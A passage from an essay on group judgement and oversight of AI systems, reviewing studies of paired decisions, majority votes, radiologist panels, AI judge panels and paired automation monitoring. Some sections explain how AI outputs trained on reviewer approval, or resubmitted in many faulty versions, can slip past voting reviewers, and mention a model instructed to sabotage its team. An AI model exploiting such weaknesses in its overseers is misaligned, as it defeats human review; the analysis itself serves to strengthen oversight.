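In the second experiment, the researchers secretly made the display noisy, and so harder to read, for one partner, both or neither, at random on each trial. When both displays were equally clear or equally noisy, the 11 pairs again beat their better members. When only one display was noisy, the pairs showed no reliable gain. Where the weaker partner had less than about 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than the stronger partner alone.

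Two further experiments separated the effect of talking from the effect of learning the correct answers. In one, 14 pairs saw each other's choices but could not talk, and the computer picked one partner to settle each disagreement. These pairs did not outperform their better members, even though they learned the correct answer every time. In the other, 11 pairs talked but never learned the answers, and they still outperformed their better members. The second result is encouraging for overseers, who often don't find out whether they were right.

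### Where the 41% threshold comes from

Bahrami and colleagues compared four explanations of how pairs reach a joint answer. If partners settled disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair's sensitivity would be the average of the two. If they learned who was better and always followed that person, the pair would equal its better member. A pair could do better than both partners if they told each other how confident they were on each trial, or if they also conveyed how reliable their eyesight was. Only the explanation based on confidence alone fitted both the matched and the unequal pairs.

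The formula follows from treating confidence as the strength of what a person saw, divided by the typical size of that person's random error. On this scale, a given target produces a signal proportional to the person's sensitivity, s, while everyone's random error has a size of 1. Suppose the partners add their confidence together, counting it as positive for the first display and negative for the second, and choose the display that comes out ahead. Their signals add up to s₁ + s₂. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined error is √(1² + 1²), or √2, instead of 2. The pair's sensitivity is therefore:

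(s₁ + s₂) / √2

If s₁ is the better partner's sensitivity and s₂ is the weaker partner's, the pair outperforms the better partner when (s₁ + s₂) / √2 > s₁, or equivalently when s₂ > (√2 − 1) × s₁. The weaker partner therefore needs more than about 41% of the better partner's sensitivity. Below that point, the weaker partner adds too little signal to make up for the extra random error.

Suppose Farah has a sensitivity of 1, Gus 0.8 and Hana 0.2. The last three columns show how often each would be right about a target that Farah alone gets right 84% of the time.

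| Pair | Pair's sensitivity | Farah alone | Weaker partner alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah and Gus | 1.8 / √2 = 1.27 | 84% | 79% | 90% |
| Farah and Hana | 1.2 / √2 = 0.85 | 84% | 58% | 80% |

Farah gains six percentage points by working with Gus and loses four by working with Hana. A partner exactly at the threshold would get this target right 66% of the time. On an easier target that Farah gets right 95% of the time, that partner would be right about 75% of the time.

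The results of the second experiment came close to these predictions. A straight line fitted to the data puts the break-even point at about 43%, though the ratio of the partners' sensitivities explained only about half the variation in how much pairs gained or lost.

Farah and Hana could avoid the loss if they knew how much better Farah was. If they gave Hana's confidence a fifth of the weight of Farah's, their joint sensitivity would be √(1² + 0.2²), or about 1.02, slightly higher than Farah's alone. According to *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, pairs fall short because people express what they saw and how reliable it is as a single quantity. When Hana says she is fairly sure, Farah can't tell whether Hana had a good view of a faint target or a poor view of what looked like a strong one.

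Bahrami and colleagues advise people of very different ability not to collaborate on such decisions and to rely on the better judge instead. They say researchers still need to test whether the limit holds for other kinds of joint work. It probably matters less where people can prove their answers, for example by showing a failing test, and more for quick judgements where they have little evidence to argue from, such as whether a reply is subtly manipulative.

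### Taking the more confident answer

If the benefit comes from sharing confidence, a pair may not need to talk. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) gave 38 people the same visual task. They worked alone and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Koriat then matched them by accuracy into 19 pairs who never met and, on each trial, used the more confident partner's answer. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better partner. The rule beat the better partner in 18 of the 19 pairs, and adding a third person raised its accuracy to 71.9%. The rule also worked for questions about which of two European countries had the larger area or population.

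Koriat's pairs were well matched. *Does interaction matter?* compared the same rule, which picks the answer with the higher confidence rating, with real discussion. The two were equally accurate for partners of nearly equal reliability, but discussion was more accurate for partners of different reliability. People who talk to each other apparently judge how far to believe the other person's confidence, which the rule can't do. Even so, discussion is not necessarily better for unequal pairs than letting the stronger partner decide.

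The rule also fails on questions that most people get wrong. Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, and when two people disagree about whether it is Sydney or Canberra, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong. Koriat found the same pattern when people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. On the items that misled most people, the more confident answer was right 19.9% of the time, the weaker partner's answer 25.2%, the better partner's 26.6%, and the less confident answer 31.9%.

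Koriat's explanation is that confidence in an answer rises with how many people share it, whether or not it is true. People answer a question using much the same cues. If most of those cues point to Sydney as Australia's capital, most people will choose Sydney and feel sure of it. The few who choose Canberra will have noticed more conflicting cues and feel less sure.

If the more confident person dominates, a pair will do better than its members on questions most people get right and worse on questions most people get wrong. Koriat (2015) calls this the amplification hypothesis in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Koriat's work shows that partners keep relying on confidence even when it misleads them.

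On the line and shape tasks, the rule scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the better partner when most people were right and 6.7 points lower when most were wrong. At those rates, it helps overall only if most people are wrong on fewer than about a third of the items. A random sample of an AI system's routine outputs may well meet that condition, but a set of answers that auditors picked for having fooled earlier reviewers probably would not. Taking the less confident answer instead helps only if the laboratory already knows that most reviewers are wrong.

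The 41% formula applies only when partners' errors are independent, which may not be true on the misleading items. If a fluent but false answer fools both Farah and Gus for the same reason, they will agree on it and have nothing to discuss.

Koriat also tested whether a second person's answer helps more than a second answer from the same person. When people repeated the line and shape tasks a week later, choosing the more confident of their two answers raised their accuracy on the ordinary items by only 1.3 points over their average. One person's two answers tended to agree (a correlation of .63), while answers from two different people were almost unrelated (.02). Having one reviewer check the same output twice is therefore a poor substitute for adding a second reviewer of similar ability.

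### Partners who treat each other as equals

In the experiment with noisy displays, the weaker partner could change from one trial to the next, so the pairs had little chance to learn whom to trust. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues tested whether partners adjust to a lasting difference in ability, using a visual task in Denmark, Iran and China. They estimated how much weight each partner gave to the other's opinion and compared it with the best possible weighting. Partners gave each other nearly equal weight whatever the difference in their ability, even when the researchers told them about the difference or paid them for accurate joint decisions.

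Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) reports that, in a study of 98 men, weaker partners who were right about 30% of the time still followed the stronger partner only about half the time. The 30% presumably refers to trials on which the partners disagreed, since there were only two possible answers. A weaker partner who always followed the stronger one on those trials would have been right 70% of the time, compared with 50% if he did so on a random half of them.

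*Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may weight opinions equally to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a difficult decision. People also tend to match each other's level of confidence. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes a study by Fusaroli and colleagues in which partners came to express confidence in more similar ways, and pairs gained more accuracy when they did. Matching helps two equally good judges if it makes "fairly sure" mean the same thing from both of them, but it hides the difference in ability when one judge is much worse.

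A preference for one's own opinion could also make weaker partners reluctant to defer. In one study that Mannes and colleagues describe, people made an estimate, received another person's, and could then revise their own. They kept their own estimate 36% of the time and switched fully to the other person's only 10% of the time. But this preference can't fully explain equal weighting, because it would have led stronger partners to give weaker ones too little weight, and they actually gave them too much.

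One possible remedy is to skip the private answers. In *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, pairs that had gained nothing from discussing their private answers did better when they negotiated a joint answer straight away. Some of that improvement could be chance, since pairs picked for a poor result tend to do better next time. But a second experiment, which used hidden noise to make the partners unequal, also found that immediate negotiation helped.

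This conflicts with the usual advice that reviewers should form their own views before they meet. Perhaps people who have committed to an answer feel obliged to defend it. But private answers show who is usually right, and they can reveal disagreements that a quick joint decision would hide. A laboratory could collect and score private answers during a trial period, then decide which reviewers should work together and whose judgement should prevail.

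### Can groups recognise their expert?

Sometimes expertise is obvious. If a diner has a cardiac arrest in a restaurant, to use an example from Mannes and colleagues, the sensible response is to ask for a doctor rather than take a poll. Most teams have less evidence of who the expert is. Studies comparing people's views of each other's expertise with their actual expertise have found anything from moderate agreement to none, and in some cases a negative relationship.

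In a 1982 paper, Philip Yetton and Preston Bottger tested a "best-member strategy", in which a group finds its most able member and adopts that person's answer. Bottger's doctoral thesis involved 400 people and 70 interacting groups, and used the NASA moon exercise, where people rank 15 items by how useful they would be to a crew stranded on the moon. Bottger reports in *Group composition and performance* that members thought the people who talked most had the most influence, but actual influence depended mainly on expertise. Groups can apparently make some use of their experts without being able to identify them.

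Bottger also found that groups used their members' knowledge best when people took part in proportion to their expertise. This is another reason not to enforce equal speaking time. But a group can divide speaking time by expertise only if it has some idea of who the experts are.

Telling a team who its expert is seems to help. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier research on people, including the 1982 paper and a 2002 study by Bryan Bonner, Michael Baumann and Reeshad Dalal. By their account, human teams reliably perform at the expert's level when they know who the expert is, but usually beat only their average member when they don't. If they are right, identifying the expert improves a team's performance but gives no gain over letting the expert work alone.

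"Reliably" is probably too strong. The feedback in the 1996 experiment did not help groups match their most accurate member. Pairs in Mahmoodi and colleagues' study kept weighting each other's judgments almost equally after they learned who was better. The type of task may explain some of the difference. An expert on survival can give reasons for ranking oxygen above matches, and the others can judge those reasons, whereas someone who glimpsed a faint patch can only say how sure they are.

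It also matters who has the final say. In *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024), accurate performance feedback helped people identify expertise. But groups did badly when the researchers gave them this feedback and then put the worst performer in charge. Doing so without the feedback did not have the same effect. The researchers suggest that decisions suffer when members know that power and expertise don't match. A laboratory that scores its reviewers and shares the results should therefore be prepared to change who makes the final decision, because the scores may otherwise do more harm than good.

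### Teams of AI agents

Teams of language models can also fail to use their best member. Pappu and colleagues had teams of four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then took a majority vote. On five sets of test questions, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below what they would have scored by following a correct member whenever they had one. That benchmark is close to the "truth wins" standard from the dispute over student teams, and it is much harder to meet than the score of the best single model.

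| Test | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Always following a correct member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The range from 6.3% to 41.1% is for teams that did not know which model was the expert. These teams scored below the best single model on all five tests, but by two points or less on four of them, a small gap on tests of 100 questions. When the researchers told teams which model was strongest on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four tests. Nobody would normally have this information, since the researchers chose the expert by checking which models had answered correctly. The teams still used only part of it, scoring 36% on Humanity's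 Last Exam when perfect use of the expert would have given them 47.5%.

Naming the expert did not narrow the gap between the team and the expert in two survival exercises, where one model received the official experts' reasoning about every item. On the moon exercise, the team's ranking error was 79% larger than the expert's when the other models did not know which one was the expert, and 82% larger when they did. On a similar shipwreck exercise, the figures were 56% and 59%. Naming the experts did cut the gap, from 66% to 17%, in a hidden-profile task where each model knew about a different candidate.

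The transcripts suggest that teams fell behind their expert because the other members compromised instead of deferring. In one discussion of the moon exercise, the expert explained that a portable heater was not very useful because the crew's spacesuits already controlled their temperature. Another model called the expert's points valid, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. In that exercise, teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert (a correlation of .55), and teams whose other members deferred more to the expert stayed closer. Teams of eight also did worse relative to the expert than teams of two.

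The same habit may protect a team from a bad member. In another test on the survival exercises, the researchers gave one model the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, but the teams' results barely changed. Pappu and colleagues suggest that discussion diluted the saboteur's influence as it had the expert's. Complete deference would be dangerous if a team trusted the wrong member, so a laboratory that wants its reviewers to defer needs good evidence about whom to follow.

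These results do not establish how people behave. The survival exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models far less capable than those available in late 2026. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages them to compromise, but they did not test this, and people who give each other's opinions too much weight may do so for other reasons, such as avoiding a quarrel. The tasks also differ, since a ranking always allows a middle position, while Mahmoodi and colleagues' participants had to choose one of two answers.

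Pappu and colleagues tested only models, so their comparison with humans relies on separate studies that used different instructions and identified the expert in different ways. A fairer comparison would give teams of models and teams of people the same survival exercise, tell them who the expert is in the same words, and measure how far the other members move towards the expert's ranking.

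## Independent votes: experts who identify AI-written text and radiologists who read scans

In an independent vote, each member of a nominal group judges an answer alone, and a simple rule, usually the majority, combines their judgments. Members can't talk each other out of a correct answer, but they also can't point out facts that others missed. Some of the clearest cases of strong synergy come from such votes, including one in which people judged text written by AI.

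### Five annotators and 300 articles

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to read 300 non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI model had written each one. Half the articles came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. To produce each of the others, the researchers gave a model the title and subtitle of one of those articles and asked it to write its own version.

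The articles came in five batches of 60. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second. GPT-4o also wrote those in the third, but a model then paraphrased every sentence. OpenAI's o1-pro wrote those in the last two, and for the final batch it had detailed instructions on how to sound human.

Five annotators judged every article separately and never learned which ones they had got wrong. Most were editors, writers or proofreaders, and all used AI models at least weekly. Their hit and false-alarm rates work out as follows:

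| | AI articles missed (of 150) | Human articles wrongly flagged (of 150) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 5 | 10 | 2 | 96.0% |
| Annotator 4 | 4 | 9 | 95.7% |
| Annotator 1 | 5 | 10 | 95.0% |
| Annotator 2 | 18 | 18 | 88.0% |
| Annotator 3 | 61 | 3 | 78.7% |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 99.7% |

The vote made one mistake, compared with 12 for the best annotator, who could only be identified in hindsight. The gap is much larger if the annotator has to be chosen beforehand. After the first batch of 60 articles, a manager would have picked Annotator 2, who had made only one mistake. Annotator 2 then made 35 mistakes in the next 240 articles, while the vote made one.

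A vote can still be right when one voter has a severe weakness. Annotator 3 took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. Because o1-pro used plenty of both, Annotator 3 missed 55 of o1-pro's 60 articles, including all 30 in the final batch. The other annotators relied on different clues. Annotator 1 noticed that the models kept inventing people called Emily or Sarah, Annotator 4 looked at how an article flowed, and Annotator 5 asked whether the quotations sounded natural.

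### The arithmetic of a majority vote

If five voters are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the probability that at least three of them are right is:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The three terms cover five, four and three correct votes. At 80% accuracy each, the vote is right 94% of the time.

When the voters' accuracies differ, the method is the same, but the probability of each combination of right and wrong votes must be calculated separately. For example, the chance that Annotators 1, 2 and 3 are wrong while 4 and 5 are right is 0.05 × 0.12 × 0.213 × 0.957 × 0.96, or about 0.12%. Three or more of the five are wrong in 16 combinations, which have a combined probability of about 0.5%. If errors were independent, the vote would therefore be 99.5% accurate, making 1.5 mistakes in 300 articles. Russell and colleagues did not do this calculation, but it uses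 the rates they report, and the result is close to the one mistake they observed.

The match doesn't prove that the annotators' errors were independent. The vote made only one mistake, so its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 2%, which would be consistent with some shared errors. But even 2% is half the best annotator's error rate.

The same arithmetic suggests that the panel of five was larger than it needed to be. If the annotators' errors are independent, a vote among the three best should be right 99.4% of the time. Adding the other two raises this to 99.5% but takes two-thirds more work. Using five still made some sense because nobody knew at the start which three would be best.

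### Voters who are close to guessing

Russell and colleagues began with five people of varied backgrounds, only one of whom did well. They then recruited ten more who had experience editing AI-generated text, and tested them on five articles that most of the first group had misjudged. Five of the ten passed, and four of those also got at least 90% of the first batch right. The panel's results on that batch therefore partly reflect how its members were selected. The other four batches are a fairer test. On those 240 articles, the vote made one mistake, compared with eight for the best annotator.

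The four people who did badly at the start had rarely or never used AI for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but mistook 52% of the human ones for AI, an accuracy of about 52%. A majority vote of five such people, with independent errors, would be right about 55% of the time. Matching the best expert's 96% would take roughly 1,200 of them, and no real crowd of that size would have fully independent errors. The four were nearly as confident as the experts, rating their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4, so a laboratory couldn't find the good voters by asking people how sure they were.

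Most readers seem to be closer to these four than to the experts. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged AI-generated self-presentations with 50–52% accuracy. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people rated news texts from six models and from human writers, and their ratings did not reliably separate the two. Experience reading student work may help a little. A review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), describes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. A vote among five such lecturers would be right about 69% of the time at best.

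The models that fooled Annotator 3 date from 2024, so the 99.7% may not hold for text from current models. Software has also caught up. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on 36,427 documents in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Russell and colleagues paid each annotator $2 per article, so a verdict from five cost $10, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs about 3 cents per document. Few laboratories would now pay a human panel for this job. Russell and colleagues' experiment still matters for jobs that software can't yet do, because it shows how much a vote can add when several people are good at a task for different reasons.

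### What shared errors cost

Suppose n reviewers each rate how risky an answer is, and a laboratory averages their ratings. Each rating has a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers correlate at r. The variance of the average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. With m fully independent reviewers it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

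m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Error correlation | Worth of 5 reviewers | Worth of 100 reviewers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between reviewers is 0.3, adding 95 more reviewers is equivalent to adding one independent reviewer. A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent reviewers, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is about 3.3.

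The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to yes-or-no votes, where the result depends on how the errors overlap. Suppose five reviewers each judge 80% of answers correctly. They all misjudge the same 7% of answers, and their mistakes on the other 93% are independent. Their errors then correlate at about 0.3. The majority vote is right 91% of the time, compared with 94% if all their mistakes were independent. No panel of such reviewers, however large, could exceed 93%.

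Shared errors reduce the reliability of a unanimous vote even more. If the five reviewers' errors were fully independent, about one unanimous verdict in 1,000 would be wrong. With the seven answers that fool everyone, about one in seven is wrong. A laboratory that treats approval by all five as near-certainty could be badly mistaken without seeing any disagreement among them.

A laboratory can check whether its reviewers' errors are independent by giving them answers whose correctness it already knows. If the errors are independent, two reviewers who are each 80% accurate should both be wrong on about 8 of 200 such answers. If they are both wrong on 18, the correlation between their errors is about 0.3.

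### Why overseers might make the same mistakes

Shared training is one likely cause of shared errors. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, the vote was wrong only once, on an o1-pro article that three annotators took for human writing. These three relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure, and the article had too few of the usual signs of AI writing in either.

Russell and colleagues suggest teaching every annotator the full range of clues. This would probably make each annotator more accurate, but it could also make them more likely to share the same mistakes. A majority vote of five annotators who are each 88% accurate and make independent errors would be right 98.6% of the time. If training raised each annotator to 92% but left them all misjudging the same 5% of answers, the vote could be right at most 95% of the time. Training that covered everyone's blind spots would avoid this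 problem, but a laboratory can only cover the blind spots it knows about.

Written guidelines carry a similar risk, because one bad rule reaches every reviewer. For example, Claude Opus 5.5, a model that Desai and colleagues tested, sometimes argued that a text must be human-written because it contained a date earlier than 2022. On texts where a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written the words, the model's accuracy was 35% when it used this argument and 80% otherwise. Five people who followed the same rule would tend to misjudge the same texts.

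The most worrying cause is an AI output shaped to win approval. Russell and colleagues tested a mild version of this in their final batch. They paid the annotators to list the clues they used, compiled these into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past a reader who followed it. The vote still classified all 60 articles correctly, although Annotator 3 caught none of the AI articles and Annotator 1 wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human ones, more than in the other four batches combined.

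That result is reassuring, but instructions in a prompt put much less pressure on reviewers than training does. If developers train a model on whether reviewers approve its answers, training will favour the errors that most reviewers miss, which a vote can't filter out. Repeated attempts have a similar effect even when reviewers' errors are independent. Five reviewers who each miss 20% of faulty answers will pass about 6% of them in a majority vote. If an AI agent can submit 20 different faulty versions, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will pass.

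### Mammograms

Medicine offers far more data on independent votes than AI oversight does. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used 101 American radiologists' 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists read the mammograms as a test, and the researchers knew which women had cancer. On average, a radiologist recalled 76% of the women with cancer for further examination, but also 34% of those without it.

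The researchers drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists, 2,500 for each group size, and combined their separate readings by computer. They tried three rules. The simplest was to recall a woman if most of the group would have recalled her. The second, a quorum rule, was to recall her if the share of votes for recall reached a threshold, which the researchers set using half of the mammograms and tested on the other half. The third also gave more weight to radiologists who had done well on the first half.

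Under all three rules, groups found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than their best radiologist. The gains levelled off at around nine readers. Weighting the votes helped only slightly, and it requires a record of each reader's accuracy.

Groups of radiologists gained much less from voting than they would have if their errors had been independent, which shows that they shared many errors. If five readers had the average hit and false-alarm rates and made independent errors, their majority vote would recall 91% of women with cancer and 21% of healthy women. With a quorum set to find more cancers, real groups of five recalled 86% of women with cancer but about as many healthy women as a single reader did. With a quorum set to reduce false alarms, they recalled 23% of healthy women but found no more cancers than a single reader. The radiologists presumably shared errors because some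 tumours are hard for everyone to see and some healthy tissue looks suspicious to everyone.

The quorum rule could be especially useful to overseers, because a majority vote can do worse than a single reviewer when most reviewers miss a fault. Suppose each of five reviewers notices a subtle security hole 40% of the time and wrongly reports one in 5% of safe programs. If their errors are independent, a majority will catch only 32% of the holes. A rule that acts when at least two reviewers report a hole will catch 66% and wrongly stop only 2% of safe programs. Wolf and colleagues explain that the threshold has to lie between the average false-alarm rate and the average hit rate, which here means between 5% and 40% of the reviewers. Two reports out of five is 40%, the top of that range. Acting on a single report would catch more holes but cause many more false alarms.

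In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram separately and discuss the ones they disagree about. Wolf and colleagues could not test whether a vote would do better than this, because their data came from people who worked alone.

### How similar the voters need to be

A vote among randomly chosen radiologists beat the best of them, but that doesn't hold for every mix of abilities. In a study summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues combined more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors, using either a majority vote or the most confident doctor's diagnosis. The combined diagnosis was better than the best doctor's only when the doctors had similar accuracy, and it was worse when their accuracy differed too much. This held for groups of different sizes, whether the best doctor was excellent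 or mediocre.

*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same with X-rays and MRI scans of the lower back. It recommends combining ratings when nobody knows how accurate each rater is, since the group will at least beat the average rater.

Simple algebra shows how similar is similar enough in a vote of three. Say the best reviewer has accuracy a and the other two have accuracy b, with independent errors. The vote differs from the best reviewer's answer only when both of the others disagree with it. They correct a mistake with probability (1 − a)b² and overrule a right answer with probability a(1 − b)². The vote therefore beats the best reviewer when:

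(b / (1 − b))² > a / (1 − a)

If the best of three reviewers is right 80% of the time, the other two must each be right more than 67% of the time for a majority vote to beat the best reviewer alone. That threshold rises to 75% if the best reviewer is right 90% of the time, and to about 91% at 99%. These figures apply when the reviewers' errors are independent. Two weaker reviewers with the same blind spot will wrongly overrule the best one more often.

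This condition resembles the 41% threshold for pairs who discuss what they saw, but it is easier for a laboratory to apply because it requires only each reviewer's score on a set of test answers. A security team with one outstanding specialist and two generalists may well not meet it. Giving the specialist's vote more weight would help, and if the gap in skill is large enough, the best approach is to follow the specialist's vote every time.

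### Panels of AI judges

Laboratories increasingly use AI models to judge other models' outputs, and several papers from 2026 test whether a panel of such judges beats its best member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how short texts relate to each other, such as whether one statement follows from another. The answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct.

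| Question set | Best single judge | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% |

The panel did no better than its best judge on the first set of questions and worse on the other two. The judges' errors correlated at between 0.33 and 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. All nine were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 questions in the first set, and even their unanimous answers on that set were right only 91% of the time. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

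Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which the human annotators disagreed, so if the models all chose a defensible minority answer, it would count as a shared error. But other researchers have found similar overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed did not remove the shared errors.

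A panel worth few independent votes can still beat its best judge. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. They were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. This result may differ from Kohli's because Kohli's best judge was further ahead of the others, at least on SNLI, so the weaker votes diluted its answers. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt did.

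These figures are for models and may not apply to people. But they are a reason for a laboratory that uses both human and AI judges to measure how often the judges make the same mistakes before counting their votes.

### Fewer votes for the same accuracy

Not every panel member has to read every case. Wolf and colleagues suggest having two radiologists read each mammogram and asking more only when they disagree. In a panel of three, the third vote can't change the majority once the first two agree. If independent reviewers are each 80% accurate, the first two will disagree on 32% of answers, so the laboratory needs an average of 2.3 readings per answer instead of three to get the same 90% accuracy.

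Reviewers' confidence may also show which cases need extra votes because, as Koriat found, people feel surer of answers that others share. In *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, medical experts showed the same pattern, and they were more likely to reverse a diagnosis months later if they had been less confident in it. When a single reviewer reports being unsure about a case, a panel would therefore probably disagree about it.

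Neither method helps with answers that everybody confidently gets wrong, since these produce no disagreement or doubt. A laboratory can estimate how many of these errors there are by sending a random sample of the answers the first two reviewers agreed on to another reviewer, preferably one with different training.

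## Two people monitoring one automated system

A second person should help most when an alarm from either person is enough to stop the system. If two monitors each miss 30% of an AI system's faults, and their misses are independent, 9% of the faults will get past both (0.3 × 0.3). A third such monitor would cut that to 2.7%. Engineers use this calculation to justify spare components in aircraft and power plants, and safety experts have long recommended adding people for the same reason.

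The calculation assumes that the monitors don't tend to miss the same faults, which is often false, as it was for the radiologists. It also assumes that each person works as hard with a partner as alone. A pump works the same with or without a spare, but a person who knows a colleague is watching the same screen may check less. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, draw on a theory by the psychologists Karau and Williams that people put effort into a shared task only to the extent that they expect it to make a difference. One diligent person can often do all the checking an automated system needs, so each partner can easily assume the other is doing it.

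### Two-person crews in a flight simulation

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that two-person crews missed automation failures as often as people working alone. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. They steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. An automated aid announced most events that needed a response, but it failed to announce six, and six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

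On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither figure differed significantly between pairs and individuals. If both members of a pair had missed 31% of the events independently, the pair would have missed about 10%, or 0.6 of an event instead of nearly two. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected a gain that large, but might not have detected a gain of half an event.

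In each pair of students, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the display and worked through multiplication problems, so neither monitored full-time. The researchers did not record who checked what, so it is unclear whether the co-pilots loafed, were too busy with the arithmetic, or trusted the aid as much as the pilots did. In a separate experiment, individuals with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of six unannounced events, while individuals without it missed only 0.2. A second person who relies on the same aid is likely to overlook the same events.

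Cymek and colleagues cite a 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier, Skitka and others as further evidence that a second person brings no obvious benefit. This evidence may be weaker than it sounds. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA simulation with pilots, probably the same study, that had no comparable group of pilots flying alone. Such a study can show that crews make these errors, but not whether a pilot flying alone would have made more.

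### Fewer checks with a partner

Cymek and colleagues measured checking directly. They had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. The participants ordered supplies, changed coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings. Some worked alone. Others were told that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system, that both were responsible for its safety, and that only the team's result would count. A partition separated the partners, and they were not allowed to talk.

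| | Full checks out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| Person with a partner | 85 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125 | 87% |

People with a partner made about a quarter fewer checks than people working alone. If both partners had checked as often as someone working alone, and independently of each other, together they would have covered about 137 of the 144 diagnoses. They covered 125, which was not significantly more than the 112 covered by one person working alone.

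The second person may still have helped. The pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked on average, compared with 32 for people working alone, and with only about nine pairs the experiment could easily have missed a real gain. But the pairs' advantage was clearest in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked more often, people with a partner checked slightly less often, and the gap nearly closed. A laboratory that tries paired monitoring for an afternoon may therefore see a benefit that doesn't last.

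Participants with a partner did not report significantly lower motivation than the others. The software's record of their clicks revealed the problem, but asking monitors whether they are still trying hard probably would not.

The automation in this experiment never failed, so the results show how often people checked it but not whether they would have caught faults. In an earlier experiment with 46 people, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) found that people who believed they had a partner both checked less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures.

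### When monitors expect individual feedback

Cymek then tested a remedy in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). In two experiments, participants worked either alone or with a partner. Some of the paired participants heard that only the team's performance would count, and the rest expected to learn afterwards how well they had done individually.

Partners who did not expect individual feedback each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. Partners who expected feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, so pairs did better than one person. Manzey and colleagues had also found that expecting feedback reduced this loss. The same group of researchers in Berlin ran all of these experiments using similar tasks, so a replication elsewhere would be valuable.

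A 25% drop turns a catch rate of 70% into 52.5%. Two monitors at that level, with independent misses, would together catch 1 − 0.475², or about 77% of faults, not 91%. That is still better than the 70% that one person would catch alone, so loafing of this size doesn't always cancel the benefit of a partner. It depends on how good the monitors are to begin with:

| One person alone | Pair, no loafing | Pair, each catching 25% less | Drop at which a pair only equals one person |
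|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 61% | 41% |
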